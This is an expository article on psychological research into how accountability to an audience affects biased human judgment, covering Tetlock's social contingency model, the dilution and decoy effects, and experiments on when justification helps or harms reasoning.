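# Accountability to an Audience and Its Effects on Biased Judgment

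## What accountability is and the three ways people respond to it

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments or actions to other people. A doctor who must present a diagnosis to colleagues is accountable in this sense, and so is a loan officer whose files go to a review committee. Since the early 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others have run experiments comparing the thinking of participants who expect to explain their judgments to someone with that of participants who expect to stay anonymous. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the results and asked when accountability weakens biases in judgment, when it has no effect on them and when it makes them worse.

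Research suggests that having to justify a judgment does not always improve it. Some people who expect to justify themselves look for flaws in a view before they adopt it. Others shift towards their audience's view, or find more reasons to support what they have already said. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical.

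### Who must answer to whom, and for what

Tetlock defines accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules, and with what consequences for meeting or missing the standard. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) gives the fullest wording of this definition. The audience is the person or body to whom someone must answer. Each part of the definition can vary independently. In Tetlock and Mellers's example, an intelligence analyst may answer to equals or superiors, who may or may not have made their own opinions plain, may be friendly or adversarial, and may care about the analyst's reasoning or only about whether the forecast came true. The consequences for people who fail to justify themselves range from scornful stares to the loss of livelihood, liberty or life, according to *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*. A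 call for "more accountability" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies each of these parts.

Lerner and Tetlock define an accountable person as someone who expects, openly or tacitly, to be "called on to justify one's beliefs, feelings, and actions to others". Sluga's *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability in organisations, notes that some management researchers count an employee as accountable if rewards and penalties follow from an evaluation, even when nobody asks for an explanation. Sluga keeps both a narrow sense that requires justification and a broad one that doesn't. The difference matters when comparing experiments, because two studies of accountability may have put their participants in quite different positions.

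Lerner and Tetlock divide an ordinary demand for justification into four parts that could each affect thinking: another person will observe what someone does, can link it to them personally, will evaluate it by some standard, and wants to hear reasons for it. In daily life, some of these can occur without the others. A shopper on camera is observed but doesn't owe anyone reasons. A candidate in a multiple-choice exam is identifiable and expects a mark, but explains nothing. An anonymous referee gives reasons to an author who will never learn the referee's name.

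In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues tested which of these parts of accountability reduces one bias, the habit of overrating oneself. Students wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore another planet, then graded their own work. In the third of four experiments, with 150 students, one group expected to defend their grades under their own names to a doctoral student in English composition. A second group expected to defend them anonymously in writing, and a third did not expect to defend them. On an 11-point scale, the named group gave itself 7.21 on average, the anonymous group 7.94 and the unaccountable group 8.27. The gap between the last two was too small to distinguish from chance, so having to give reasons did little when students were anonymous. The fourth experiment traced the effect of being identifiable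 to the expectation of evaluation, which turned students' attention to their weaknesses as writers.

In the third experiment, 21 of the 49 anonymous students who answered a check question thought they would not have to explain their grades, so accountability was weaker in that group than the researchers intended. The result remained when Sedikides and colleagues adjusted for this. The evidence comes from one team studying one bias, but it suggests that collecting unsigned explanations on a form would probably not help much.

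### What counts as a biased judgment, and how researchers score thinking

A judgment is biased when it departs in a consistent direction from some standard of good judgment, such as logic, probability or the known facts. Suppose two people read the same evidence about a stranger in different orders and reach different verdicts because each was swayed by what came first. Psychologists call this the primacy effect. Order should not matter, so at least one of the verdicts is wrong. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, list earlier experiments in which accountability reduced the primacy effect, overconfidence in predictions about other people, and the tendency to attribute someone's behaviour to character while ignoring the pressures they were under. But Tetlock and Mellers also cite experiments in which accountable people clung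 harder to failing investments, gave weight to nearly worthless clues or became too averse to risk.

Many of the questions people argue about have no agreed standard for judging answers, so there is no basis for calling an answer biased. For example, no fact settles whether the state should execute murderers. When researchers ask about such issues, they score how people think, not whether they are right. The measure Tetlock has used most is integrative complexity, which runs from 1 to 7. Trained coders read what a person has written and assess differentiation and integration. Differentiation is the number of distinct sides of the question that the writer recognises. Integration is how far the writer connects those sides, and it requires differentiation because a writer who recognises only one side has nothing to connect.

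Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the scale with answers on capital punishment. Someone who scores 1 condemns the practice as barbaric, appeals to the commandment against killing, and finds it hard to see why anyone would disagree. Someone who scores 3 is torn because some crimes seem to demand death but courts make mistakes and an innocent person might die, and does not connect the two considerations. Someone who scores 5 explains the disagreement as a matter of whether one takes the victim's or the criminal's point of view, and reconciles the two by supporting execution only where guilt is beyond doubt and the crime is especially vicious. A score of 7 requires a grasp of complex trade-offs between values, and none of the 325 participants in their experiment reached it. Even scores are intermediate. Average scores in the experiment were between about 1.3 and 2.1 in every condition, so the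 differences are mostly between people who see one side of a question and people who are starting to notice a second.

Coders agreed well (their scores correlated at 0.87), and the score doesn't depend on which side a writer takes, so a supporter of the death penalty can score 1 as easily as an opponent. The scale measures complexity, not accuracy, and a correct one-line answer scores lower than a confused one that considers several bad arguments. Tetlock, who has applied the measure to presidential speeches, explained to Beck that "however" and "although" raise the score and "moreover" does not. Because coders can score only words, a politician can raise the score by learning to say "however".

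### The social contingency model

In 1985, Tetlock proposed the social contingency model to explain when people respond to accountability in one way rather than another. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the 1985 paper for practitioners, the model starts from the assumptions that people everywhere have to answer to somebody for their conduct and that they generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. Tetlock compared the decision-maker to a politician with constituents to satisfy. Tetlock also assumed, from the cognitive psychology of the time, that people are "cognitive misers" who avoid mental work when a short cut will do. Later versions of the model, as Sluga recounts, include further motives, such as the desire to understand the world and to assert one's independence, but the model mainly explains people's responses by their desire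 to win approval and save effort.

The model treats a judgment as having three stages. A loan officer, for example, studies an application, approves or refuses it, and then keeps receiving news about the borrower that can no longer change the decision. How the officer responds to a demand for an explanation depends on when the demand comes and what the officer knows about the people who will be asking.

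Suppose the officer has not yet decided and knows that the review committee likes to see loans approved. The easiest way to please the committee is to approve the loan. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic: people take the position their audience will obviously accept and skip weighing the pros and cons. The result is conformity, which means that people shift their stated views towards what they know or think the audience believes. Tetlock told Beck that people often do this without noticing, though sometimes they do it on purpose and return to their original view once the audience has gone. Sluga gives the example of managers who must explain performance ratings to the staff they are rating, and who tend to rate them too kindly.

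When the officer doesn't know what the committee wants, there is no safe position to copy, and any position might draw an objection. To win approval, the officer has to work out what a reasonable critic could say against each option and have an answer ready, which means finding the weak points in a view before adopting it. This is called preemptive self-criticism. The officer has the same two motives as before, but does the extra work because copying the committee's view is no longer possible.

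In the last case, the officer has already signed the approval when the committee asks for an explanation. Changing sides now would look weak or incompetent, and discovering good objections would only be embarrassing, so the officer looks for reasons why the decision was right. Tetlock calls this response defensive bolstering. It occurs when people are committed, meaning that they have taken a position that would be awkward or damaging to withdraw. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 business simulation by Fox and Staw, in which participants put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to face a sceptical board. Sluga notes, however, that a later team could not reproduce the finding that accountability deepens commitment to a failing course.

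People can also mix these responses. Someone facing an audience whose views are unknown may think through the objections but still shift slightly towards what they guess the audience believes, and end up with a complex, moderate opinion. Someone who knows the audience's view may come to understand it and sincerely adopt part of it.

Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, distinguish more broadly between exploratory and confirmatory thought. Exploratory thought means considering several points of view even-handedly and looking for what might be wrong with each, while confirmatory thought means building a case for one of them. Preemptive self-criticism is a form of exploratory thought, and defensive bolstering is a form of confirmatory thought.

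Knowing the audience's views mainly produces conformity, while defensive justification mainly follows from commitment and can occur even when the audience's views are unknown. In the 1989 experiment, accountable people who had already stated a position thought in simpler terms than unaccountable people, even when they did not know what their listener believed. Popular accounts often blur this distinction by saying that people explore when they do not know their audience's views and rationalise when they do. Conformity and defensive justification are easy to confuse because conforming in public can give a person a position to defend. Anyone designing a duty to explain needs a different remedy for each. Concealing the reviewer's opinion guards against conformity, but it does not help someone who has already made up their mind.

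### When to expect self-critical thought

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock go beyond timing and knowledge of the audience. They expect self-critical, effortful thinking to be most likely when six conditions hold together, for reasons that follow largely from the model.

- People learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. They then have nothing to defend, and the warning can still change how they take in the evidence.
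- They do not know the audience's views, which rules out simply agreeing with them.
- The audience cares about accuracy. If it wants loyalty or good news, then loyalty or good news is what earns its approval. Tetlock and Mellers worry about intelligence analysts who learn to prop up their political masters' mistaken picture of the world.
- The audience is reasonably well informed. Bluffing an ignorant listener is less work than thinking, but an informed one may notice the gap.
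- The audience asks how people reached the judgment and is not fixed on a particular result. People control their reasoning; luck has a hand in results.
- The audience has a legitimate reason to ask. People who sense that an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may insist on their own opinions all the harder or stop making an effort, as the review warns in a passage that Beck read out to Tetlock.

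Tetlock summarizes the core of this list as "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". "Predecisional" means that people learn they will be accountable before they weigh the evidence and settle on a view. In the interview, Tetlock added that they should respect the audience, which is close to the point about legitimacy.

The evidence is stronger for some of the six conditions than for others. The 1989 experiment varied what participants knew of the audience's views and whether they wrote down their thoughts before or after stating a position. It did not vary when they learned that they were accountable, because all the accountable participants knew before they took a stand. Sluga observes that researchers who later tried to correct particular biases tended to design their studies so that participants knew early on that they were accountable and did not know the audience's views.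 Most of these researchers reported encouraging results, which is evidence that the combination can work but gives little indication of which conditions could be left out.

Some researchers also doubt the explanation. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, a recent study of moral judgments, found no reliable benefit from asking people to account for either their reasoning or its result, and concludes that a convincing theory of how accountability reduces bias "remains elusive". Tetlock's model predicts when people will work harder and argue against themselves, but it does not explain how accountability would reduce errors that do not come from a lack of effort.

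## Deciding whether more careful thought would correct the error

A designer needs to know why people are getting the judgment wrong before choosing an audience or deciding when to warn them that they will have to explain themselves. Accountability works mainly by making people think harder, so it can correct only the errors that harder thinking corrects. A reviewer who skims files may do better after reading them properly. But a reviewer who has never learned how to interpret a test result will probably take longer and still get it wrong, and one who already gives weight to irrelevant details may start to consider even more of them.

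### Errors that shrink when people think harder

In 1983, Tetlock tested the primacy effect with the evidence in a criminal case. Participants who expected to justify their verdict remembered more of the evidence and did not give extra weight to what came first, according to a summary in Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* (1989). The likely reason is that making up your mind halfway through a file and skimming the rest is riskier when somebody will ask you about it.

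Tetlock studied over-attribution, the tendency to read too much of a person's character or beliefs into what they do, in a 1985 experiment. In the standard test, participants learn that someone was assigned to write an essay for one side of a controversy. The essay is then weak evidence of the writer's beliefs, yet participants usually conclude that the writer more or less agrees with it. Most psychologists think this happens because people quickly infer a belief from the essay but don't fully correct for the pressure on the writer, which takes a second, more effortful step. Tetlock found that accountable participants over-attributed less, as one would expect if they were more willing to take that step.

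Later experiments found a limit to this benefit. In *Judgeability Concerns*, Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999) gave 40 Belgian students an essay against euthanasia whose author had been told to write it. Half the students believed it was written for a psychology seminar, and half for a linguistics seminar. The researchers expected the psychology setting to make the essay seem more revealing, because people tend to think views on euthanasia come from personality. Students then rated the author's real attitude on a 9-point scale (1 meant completely against euthanasia). In the linguistics version, unaccountable students gave an average rating of 2.7 and accountable students 3.9, so accountability made them more cautious. In the psychology version, the averages were 2.4 and 2.1, and accountability had no reliable effect.

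With only ten students in each group, these numbers are rough, but another of the team's experiments, with 80 students, supports the same conclusion. In that experiment, the students saw no essay and could circle the midpoint of the scale if they felt unable to judge. When the researchers had described the author's task in a way that suited the topic, 10 per cent of unaccountable students declined to judge, compared with 50 to 60 per cent of accountable students. Accountability seems to help people notice that they have no evidence, but it helps much less when they have a vivid piece of evidence that only looks relevant.

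Some researchers doubt that over-attribution is an error. *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'* reopens the question, although most researchers, according to the paper, do consider over-attribution an error. It is therefore useful to have an experiment in which the correct answers are on record.

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 16 more. One group stayed anonymous. A second group was told before seeing any answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third was told only afterward. Participants who knew from the start predicted more accurately than the other two groups, and their confidence was closer to their real accuracy. They also formed more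 complex impressions of the test-takers, and Tetlock and Kim report that this added complexity accounted for the improvements.

The people who learned late that they would have to explain their predictions had the same reason to impress their audience as those told earlier. They had not yet made their predictions, but they had already read the evidence. This suggests that much of the benefit arises while people are taking in the facts, and that asking for reasons afterward cannot easily recover details nobody noticed.

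Even when an error looks like a lapse of attention, accountability might not fix it. Russo, Meloy and a colleague found that professionals partway through a decision distort new information to favour whichever option is ahead. *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest – Sometimes* (2000), from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, reports that accountability reduced this distortion only to a limited extent among salespeople and did not reduce it among auditors.

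### Errors that come from not knowing the method

Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. A patient tests positive, and the doctor wants to know how likely it is that the patient is ill. Among 1,000 people, the test will flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so the answer is about 2 per cent. Many people would guess 95 per cent. A doctor who doesn't know that the rarity of the disease matters can think carefully for an hour and still say 95 per cent, and might even defend that answer more persuasively than before.

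In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability has no effect on a bias that arises only because people don't know a formal rule for making the decision. The remedy is to teach the rule or give people a tool that applies it. Accountability may help when the bias has another cause. For example, a doctor who knows the rule but forgets to use it under time pressure might well remember it if a colleague is going to ask how they reached their figure.

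### When careful people use too much

Harder thinking can also make a judgment worse. In the dilution effect, adding irrelevant facts to relevant ones weakens a sound prediction. People who know only that a student studies 31 hours a week predict high grades. If they also learn the irrelevant facts that the student plays tennis and is cheerful, they predict grades closer to average.

Tetlock and Boettger suspected that accountability would make this worse, because if accountable people try to consider everything, they will consider irrelevant things too. They recruited 160 undergraduates and assigned 10 to each of 16 conditions. Half the students believed their answers were confidential and untraceable. The other half learned, before seeing any evidence, that they would give a taped interview about the kinds of information people use to form impressions of others.

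The students read about Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and predicted his grade point average. Tetlock and Boettger told them to predict 3.0, roughly the average at their university, if they had no useful information. Some students received only the hours of study. Others also received irrelevant facts, for example that Robert's friends thought him honest or that he had never dated anyone for more than two months. In a pretest, at least 80 per cent of raters judged each of these irrelevant facts useless for the prediction, and further checks showed that the facts were also uninformative in combination and did not suggest an average student. The remaining students received extra facts relevant to grades, which either supported or contradicted what the hours of study implied.

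A second scenario used the same design. The students read about David, a psychotherapy patient, and rated how likely he was to be a child abuser on an 11-point scale with 6 as the midpoint. The relevant facts were either alarming (violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem) or reassuring (volunteer work at a school and a wish to adopt a second child). The irrelevant facts included a skiing injury and a liking for jokes.

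The table gives the average distance between the students' predictions and the midpoint. A larger number means a bolder prediction, in whichever direction the evidence pointed.

| Information given | Grade, not accountable | Grade, accountable | Abuse rating, not accountable | Abuse rating, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
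| With contradicting facts | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts reduced the distance for grades by 0.26 (45 per cent) among unaccountable students and by 0.51 (82 per cent) among accountable students. For David, the reductions were 0.90 (38 per cent) and 2.10 (82 per cent). Accountable students who knew only the hours of study predicted grade averages about 1.24 points apart for the hard-working and the idle Robert. With the irrelevant facts added, the gap was about 0.22, so accountable students had almost stopped using the hours of study, the only relevant fact they had.

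With only relevant facts, accountable students made predictions as extreme as those of other students, and with supporting facts they made more extreme ones. For David the difference was a full point, 3.65 against 2.65, which is too large to put down to chance. If accountability had just made students stay near the middle of the scale to avoid being accused of a wild guess, their predictions would have been milder whatever the evidence. They were responding to the information, but they could not tell which parts of it to ignore.

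Comparing the second and third rows supports this reading. Unaccountable students moved much further towards the midpoint after facts that contradicted their first impression of David (to 0.15) than after irrelevant ones (to 1.45). Accountable students ended up close to the midpoint after both, at 0.25 and 0.45. They treated irrelevant facts, such as a skiing injury, almost as if they were evidence against their first impression.

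The thoughts students wrote down before each prediction show how some of them drew conclusions from irrelevant facts. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third reasoned that someone who plays sport must have plenty of energy, and so would do well. Accountable students also scored higher on integrative complexity than unaccountable students when they had irrelevant facts (2.10 against 1.50 for Robert), but not when they had only the hours of study (1.35 against 1.40).

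Complexity probably explains only part of the effect. Among students who received irrelevant facts, those who wrote more complex descriptions made milder predictions, with a correlation of −0.46 in both scenarios. When Tetlock and Boettger controlled for complexity, the link between accountability and mild predictions weakened but did not vanish. They describe the support for their explanation as moderate at most.

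Looking for a second side to the evidence can therefore help or hurt judgment. It made people less overconfident in Tetlock and Kim's task, where the evidence was mixed, but it led the students in the dilution experiment to see a second side that wasn't there.

### Whether dilution is an error at all

By ordinary statistical logic, a fact with no predictive value should get no weight, and learning it should not reduce the weight of a fact that does have predictive value. Dilution is plainly a mistake in laboratory tasks where people draw marbles from bags, because probability theory gives the right answer.

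Tetlock and Boettger also set out the case for the students. People usually tell each other only what is relevant, and the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners rely on this. A student given a sheet of facts about Robert could reasonably suppose that the researcher had included them for a reason. An accountable student had more reason to think so, because the coming interview was supposed to be about the information people use. On this view, what looks like poor judgment might be a sensible response to a slightly misleading conversation.

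The instructions weaken this defence somewhat, because they told students that they might not find the information useful and gave them a default answer. But the default was for people who had no useful information, and these students had some. Nobody told them that part of the sheet was padding. Tetlock and Boettger thought that further experiments could distinguish between the two explanations by changing how the information was presented, but they doubted that this would settle what counts as rational.

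For someone designing a duty to explain, the answer depends on who puts the file together. If a knowledgeable colleague has selected its contents, a fact's inclusion suggests that it matters, so it is reasonable to give it some weight. But if a computer system prints every field it holds, inclusion is no sign of relevance, and a conscientious reader who finds a use for every fact will predict worse than a lazy one. Tetlock and Boettger expected the effect to disappear when the extra facts were too outlandish to weave into a story, such as methane storms on Jupiter. The irrelevant facts in real files are usually easier to fit into a story, like the tennis.

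### When the wrong answer is easier to defend

Accountability increases some errors because the mistaken choice is easier to justify. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied two such errors in consumer choices. One is the attraction effect, also called the decoy effect. A shopper might be choosing between a cheap beer of fair quality and a better, more expensive one when the shop adds a third beer that is as good as the better one but costs even more. The third beer should not affect the choice between the first two, yet more people now choose the better of those two because it is clearly preferable to the third.

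Simonson expected people to lean on such comparisons more when they had to satisfy others whose tastes they did not know. People can disagree about whether quality is worth the extra money, but nobody can dispute that one beer is better value than the decoy. In the main experiment, 372 students chose among several products. Some believed their choices were confidential. Others put their names on the form and expected classmates to evaluate their choices and perhaps ask for reasons.

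Among students whose answers were confidential, 67 per cent chose the better beer when the decoy favoured it and 57 per cent when a different decoy favoured its rival, a difference of 10 percentage points. Among those who expected to justify their choices, the figures were 87 and 53 per cent, a difference of 34 points. Across the four beers and cars in Simonson's test of the effect, the difference was on average 17 points larger for students who expected to justify their choices.

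The compromise effect is the tendency to prefer the middle option. Half of Simonson's students chose an apartment 6 miles away over one in better condition 11 miles away. When the list also described a shabbier apartment 1 mile away that was no longer available, 66 per cent chose the one at 6 miles. A middle option seems safe when people don't know what their critics care about, so Simonson predicted that accountability would increase this effect too. It did in a pilot study with 147 students, but in the larger experiment the increase averaged only 2.6 points and was not statistically significant. The evidence for this increase is therefore weaker than the evidence that accountability strengthens the attraction effect.

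Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, tested the attraction effect again with 242 business students, who chose either a job for themselves or a candidate for a company to hire. In the ordinary condition, 68 per cent of students chose the option that the decoy favoured, compared with 76 per cent in the accountability condition, which was meant to make students expect to explain their decision. That difference could be due to chance, and only about half of the students in the accountability condition said afterwards that they had expected to explain themselves. A stronger demand might have had a bigger effect, but there was no sign that accountability reduced the error.

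A third group read a short reminder that they might come to regret their choice, and only 41 per cent of them chose the favoured option. The attraction effect is therefore hard to explain by ignorance alone, since the reminder taught no rule about irrelevant options. Connolly and colleagues suggest that people accept a weak reason if it will satisfy somebody else, but examine it more closely when they have to satisfy themselves. The students' written explanations fit this idea. Of the accountable students, 38 per cent pointed out that the decoy was worse than the favoured option, compared with 15 per cent in the ordinary condition, and 52 of the 53 students who said this chose the favoured option. However, they wrote these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made on other grounds.

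Similarly, in *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, accountability sometimes led people to emphasise information that was acceptable to those they answered to rather than the most accurate information. Continuing to invest in a failing project can also be easier to defend than admitting a loss, although that error also depends on an earlier commitment.

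### Classifying an error before imposing a duty to justify

The experiments suggest an order in which to check the possible causes. The checks are inferred from separate findings, and no experiment described here tests them together. They require a few dozen past cases whose right answers are now known, or at least a standard for judging those cases that everyone concerned accepts.

1. **Check whether people know the method.** Give several of them a few cases with plenty of time and ask them to work through each one aloud. If they still go wrong, and cannot say what the right method would be, train them or give them a tool that does the calculation. A duty to justify can wait.

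2. **Check whether the file contains too much.** Let some people decide from the full file and others from a short version with only the facts that are known to predict the outcome. If the short version produces better decisions, shorten the file first. Asking for reasons while the padding is still there will probably make matters worse.

3. **Check which answer is easiest to defend.** Ask a few people to write the best short justification they can for the right answer and for the usual wrong one, and have the intended audience rate both. If the wrong answer gets the better rating, accountability to that audience will tend to reward it. Brief the audience on the error, or choose a different one.

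4. **Check whether care helps.** Ask some people to read all the evidence slowly and list what counts against their first impression before they decide. If their decisions improve, the error probably does come from too little thought, and a duty to justify is worth trying. Tell people about it before they open the file, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who have no such duty.

An error may have more than one cause. A loan officer might both skim applications and give weight to applicants' hobbies. Making the officer accountable could correct the skimming but increase the weight given to hobbies. Comparing the overall error rate before and after would miss this, so the two mistakes are worth counting separately.

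## Asking for justification before a position is taken

If people get a judgment wrong because they think too little, requiring them to justify it is worth trying, but the requirement can come before or after they take a position. A loan committee could ask officers to set out the evidence and then make a recommendation, or to tick "approve" or "refuse" and then explain why. The questions are the same, but an experiment from 1989 suggests that their order affects whether people look for objections or for support.

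### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues randomly divided 325 people into eight groups of about 40. Everyone considered four policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on new American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and capital punishment.

Two of the groups were unaccountable. The researchers told them that their answers were confidential and untraceable and would be analyzed at another institution. The other six groups expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Two of these groups knew nothing about that person's views, two learned that the person was consistently liberal, and two learned that the person was consistently conservative.

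Participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts on each policy and also rated it on three seven-point scales, from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good. For each type of audience, one group wrote their thoughts first and the other gave their ratings first. Accountable participants signed their names and learned that their partner would see the ratings and discuss them. A rating was therefore a mild commitment, since it would be awkward to disown in the conversation.

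Accountable participants, like everyone else, were promised that their written thoughts would stay confidential, so they had little reason to make those thoughts look impressive. Coders scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how many sides of a question a writer recognises and connects. The table gives the average scores across the four policies.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before rating | Thoughts written after rating |
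|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those facing an unknown audience scored reliably higher than each of the other three groups. This pattern was clear for three of the policies and weaker for tuition. Among people who gave their ratings first, all three accountable groups scored lower than the unaccountable group, although the difference for a conservative audience was borderline. The two groups with an unknown audience differed most, scoring 2.05 when they wrote first and 1.39 when they rated first.

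These differences are small. The gap between 1.56 and 2.05 is about 8 per cent of the scale's six-point range. If every answer had scored either 1, for seeing one side, or 3, for seeing two sides without connecting them, an average of 1.56 would mean that 28 per cent of answers recognised a second side, and 2.05 would mean that about 53 per cent did. For people who rated first and faced an unknown audience, the figure would be about 20 per cent. Real answers also received other scores, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that the order of the tasks could change how many people notice a second side.

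### Early warning is not enough

The table's two columns differ in whether people had already committed themselves to a position when they wrote down their thoughts. The difference is not between an early and a late warning, since every accountable participant knew about the conversation before rating anything.

An organisation could warn its staff well in advance and still get defensive bolstering. For example, a bank might tell loan officers on their first day that they will have to explain every decision. If its form then asks for the decision before the reasons, the officers will be in the same position as the participants who rated first.

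Tetlock and Kim's personality experiment varied the timing of the warning, which helped only the people who heard it before reading the evidence. The two experiments suggest that a duty to explain can fail because people learn of it too late or decide too early. Neither experiment tested both problems together, so they don't show how much worse the combination would be.

The order of the tasks in the 1989 study may have changed what people wrote down, and therefore their scores, more than how they reached their view. Someone who rated first may have weighed both sides silently, settled on a rating, and then used the five minutes to prepare for the conversation. We can't tell from the ratings, because the four policies have no agreed right answers. Either way, a committee that asks for the decision first will probably read fewer of the doubts it would want to know about.

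Commitment alone did not simplify people's thinking. Unaccountable participants scored about the same for complexity whether they wrote their thoughts before or after giving their ratings (1.56 and 1.64). Tetlock and colleagues had expected commitment to simplify thinking because people like to feel consistent, and had expected accountability to add to the effect.

Most participants leaned liberal. Unaccountable participants listed an average of 1.75 liberal thoughts per policy when they wrote their thoughts before giving a rating, and 2.26 when they rated first. Their conservative thoughts hardly changed (0.78 and 0.71). Stating a view in private may have prompted people to think of more support for it without making them consider the other side much less. Among people with an unknown audience, rating first raised liberal thoughts from 1.64 to 2.08 and lowered conservative ones from 0.89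 to 0.59. Across all groups, the rise in liberal thoughts was clear, but the fall in conservative ones could have been due to chance.

On a seven-point scale, accountable participants reported being more nervous than the others (an average of 4.30, compared with 3.11), but also having more fun (3.93, compared with 3.15).

### Time to think can also lead to conformity

Asking people to think first risks shifting their ratings towards the views they expect their audience to hold. Among people who wrote their thoughts before rating, those who were unaccountable gave an average rating of 4.80, where 7 is the most liberal. The average was 5.49 for people who expected a liberal partner and 4.37 for those who expected a conservative one. People who did not know their partner's views averaged 4.68, close to the unaccountable group. Among people who rated first, the four averages were all between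 4.50 and 4.71, and the differences could have been due to chance.

This surprised Tetlock and colleagues. Their model treats agreeing with an audience as a mental shortcut, which people should be able to take without five minutes of preparation. They concluded that participants had used the time to imagine how their partner saw the issue, and had partly adopted that view. The written thoughts fit this explanation. People who expected a liberal partner listed fewer conservative thoughts than people who were not held accountable (0.49 against 0.78), and the shift in ratings shrank, but did not disappear, when the researchers controlled for the listed thoughts. However, the researchers reached this explanation after seeing the results.

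Participants shifted less towards a conservative partner than towards a liberal one, perhaps because liberal views were the norm among them. Those expecting a conservative partner also mixed liberal and conservative thoughts in their writing about as evenly as people with an unknown audience. Knowing that a critic disagrees may therefore encourage some balance, even if it also pulls people towards the critic's position.

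When people must explain their decisions, delaying the decision helps most if they cannot tell what answer their audience wants. A loan officer who knows that the committee likes approvals might use a morning of making notes to find honest-sounding reasons to approve.

### When people arrive with a position

Some people are committed to a position before they see the evidence. Politicians are an example, because voters and colleagues expect them to stand by the views they were elected on. In late 2014, 889 Danish city councillors took part in an online experiment about elder care, which councils can provide themselves or contract out to private firms. The councillors saw figures on how satisfied users were with two suppliers, and had to say which supplier had performed better. The right answer was the supplier that had satisfied 83 per cent of its users, since the other had satisfied about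 75 per cent. But the table gave raw numbers, so the councillors had to work out the percentages.

When the table called the suppliers A and B, councillors' views on privatisation were not clearly related to their answers. When it called one supplier municipal and the other private, councillors whose views clashed most with the figures had an estimated 57 per cent chance of answering correctly, compared with 92 per cent for those whose views fitted the figures best.

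Before showing another set of councillors the same table, the researchers told them they would have to justify their answer in a way suited to someone who disagreed. Their estimated chances of answering correctly ranged from 44 to 98 per cent, so having to justify an answer widened the gap from 35 to 54 percentage points. In a sample of the Danish public, the same demand narrowed the gap from 51 to 34 points. That narrowing could have been due to chance, but the difference between the politicians' and the public's responses to the demand was statistically significant.

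Laziness does not seem to explain the politicians' result. In a related experiment, 718 councillors compared two schools by opening boxes of information on a screen. Those who had to justify their answer kept the boxes open for 29.3 seconds on average, compared with 24.3 seconds for the others. If they treated the information as the councillors in the elder care experiment did, they would have used the extra time to build a case.

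Experience in office seems to matter, because the increase in bias came from councillors who had served for at least five years. The demand for a justification had no clear effect on those who had first won their seats the year before. The experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked them, and other considerations, such as fairness or staff training, when they did not. The researchers looked for these patterns only after the main analysis, in an experiment not designed to test them, so the patterns are weaker evidence than the main result. But they fit Tetlock's point to Beck that a political rival can present self-criticism as weakness, as George W. Bush did in 2004 when he successfully portrayed John Kerry as a flip-flopper.

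The wording of the request may also have contributed. The researchers asked people what they would emphasise to persuade an opponent that their answer was correct, which invites them to argue as advocates. Both groups received the same wording, so it cannot explain why politicians and the public responded differently. But asking the politicians for the best objection to their own answer might have worked better.

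By the usual definition, the councillors were accountable before the decision, because they knew before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify themselves, and they had not yet said anything about these particular suppliers. Their existing beliefs seem to have had the same effect as the ratings in the 1989 experiment. A designer should therefore ask what people have already said in public about the subject, as well as whether they have decided the case in front of them.

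### Defending a decision that is going badly

People probably have the most to defend when a decision they made is failing. Money that has been spent and cannot be recovered, called a sunk cost, should not affect whether to spend more, because it is gone either way. Yet people sometimes keep investing in a failing project because they have already put so much into it, particularly if they chose it themselves. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

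In Fox and Staw's 1979 simulation, administrators who had insecure jobs and a sceptical board spent the most on a failing policy. According to Tetlock and colleagues, accountable administrators found it harder to write off sunk costs and admit a mistake. But the biggest spenders faced a hostile audience and could lose their jobs, so the result is a poor guide to what happens when a decision is reviewed by a friendly colleague with no power to punish anyone.

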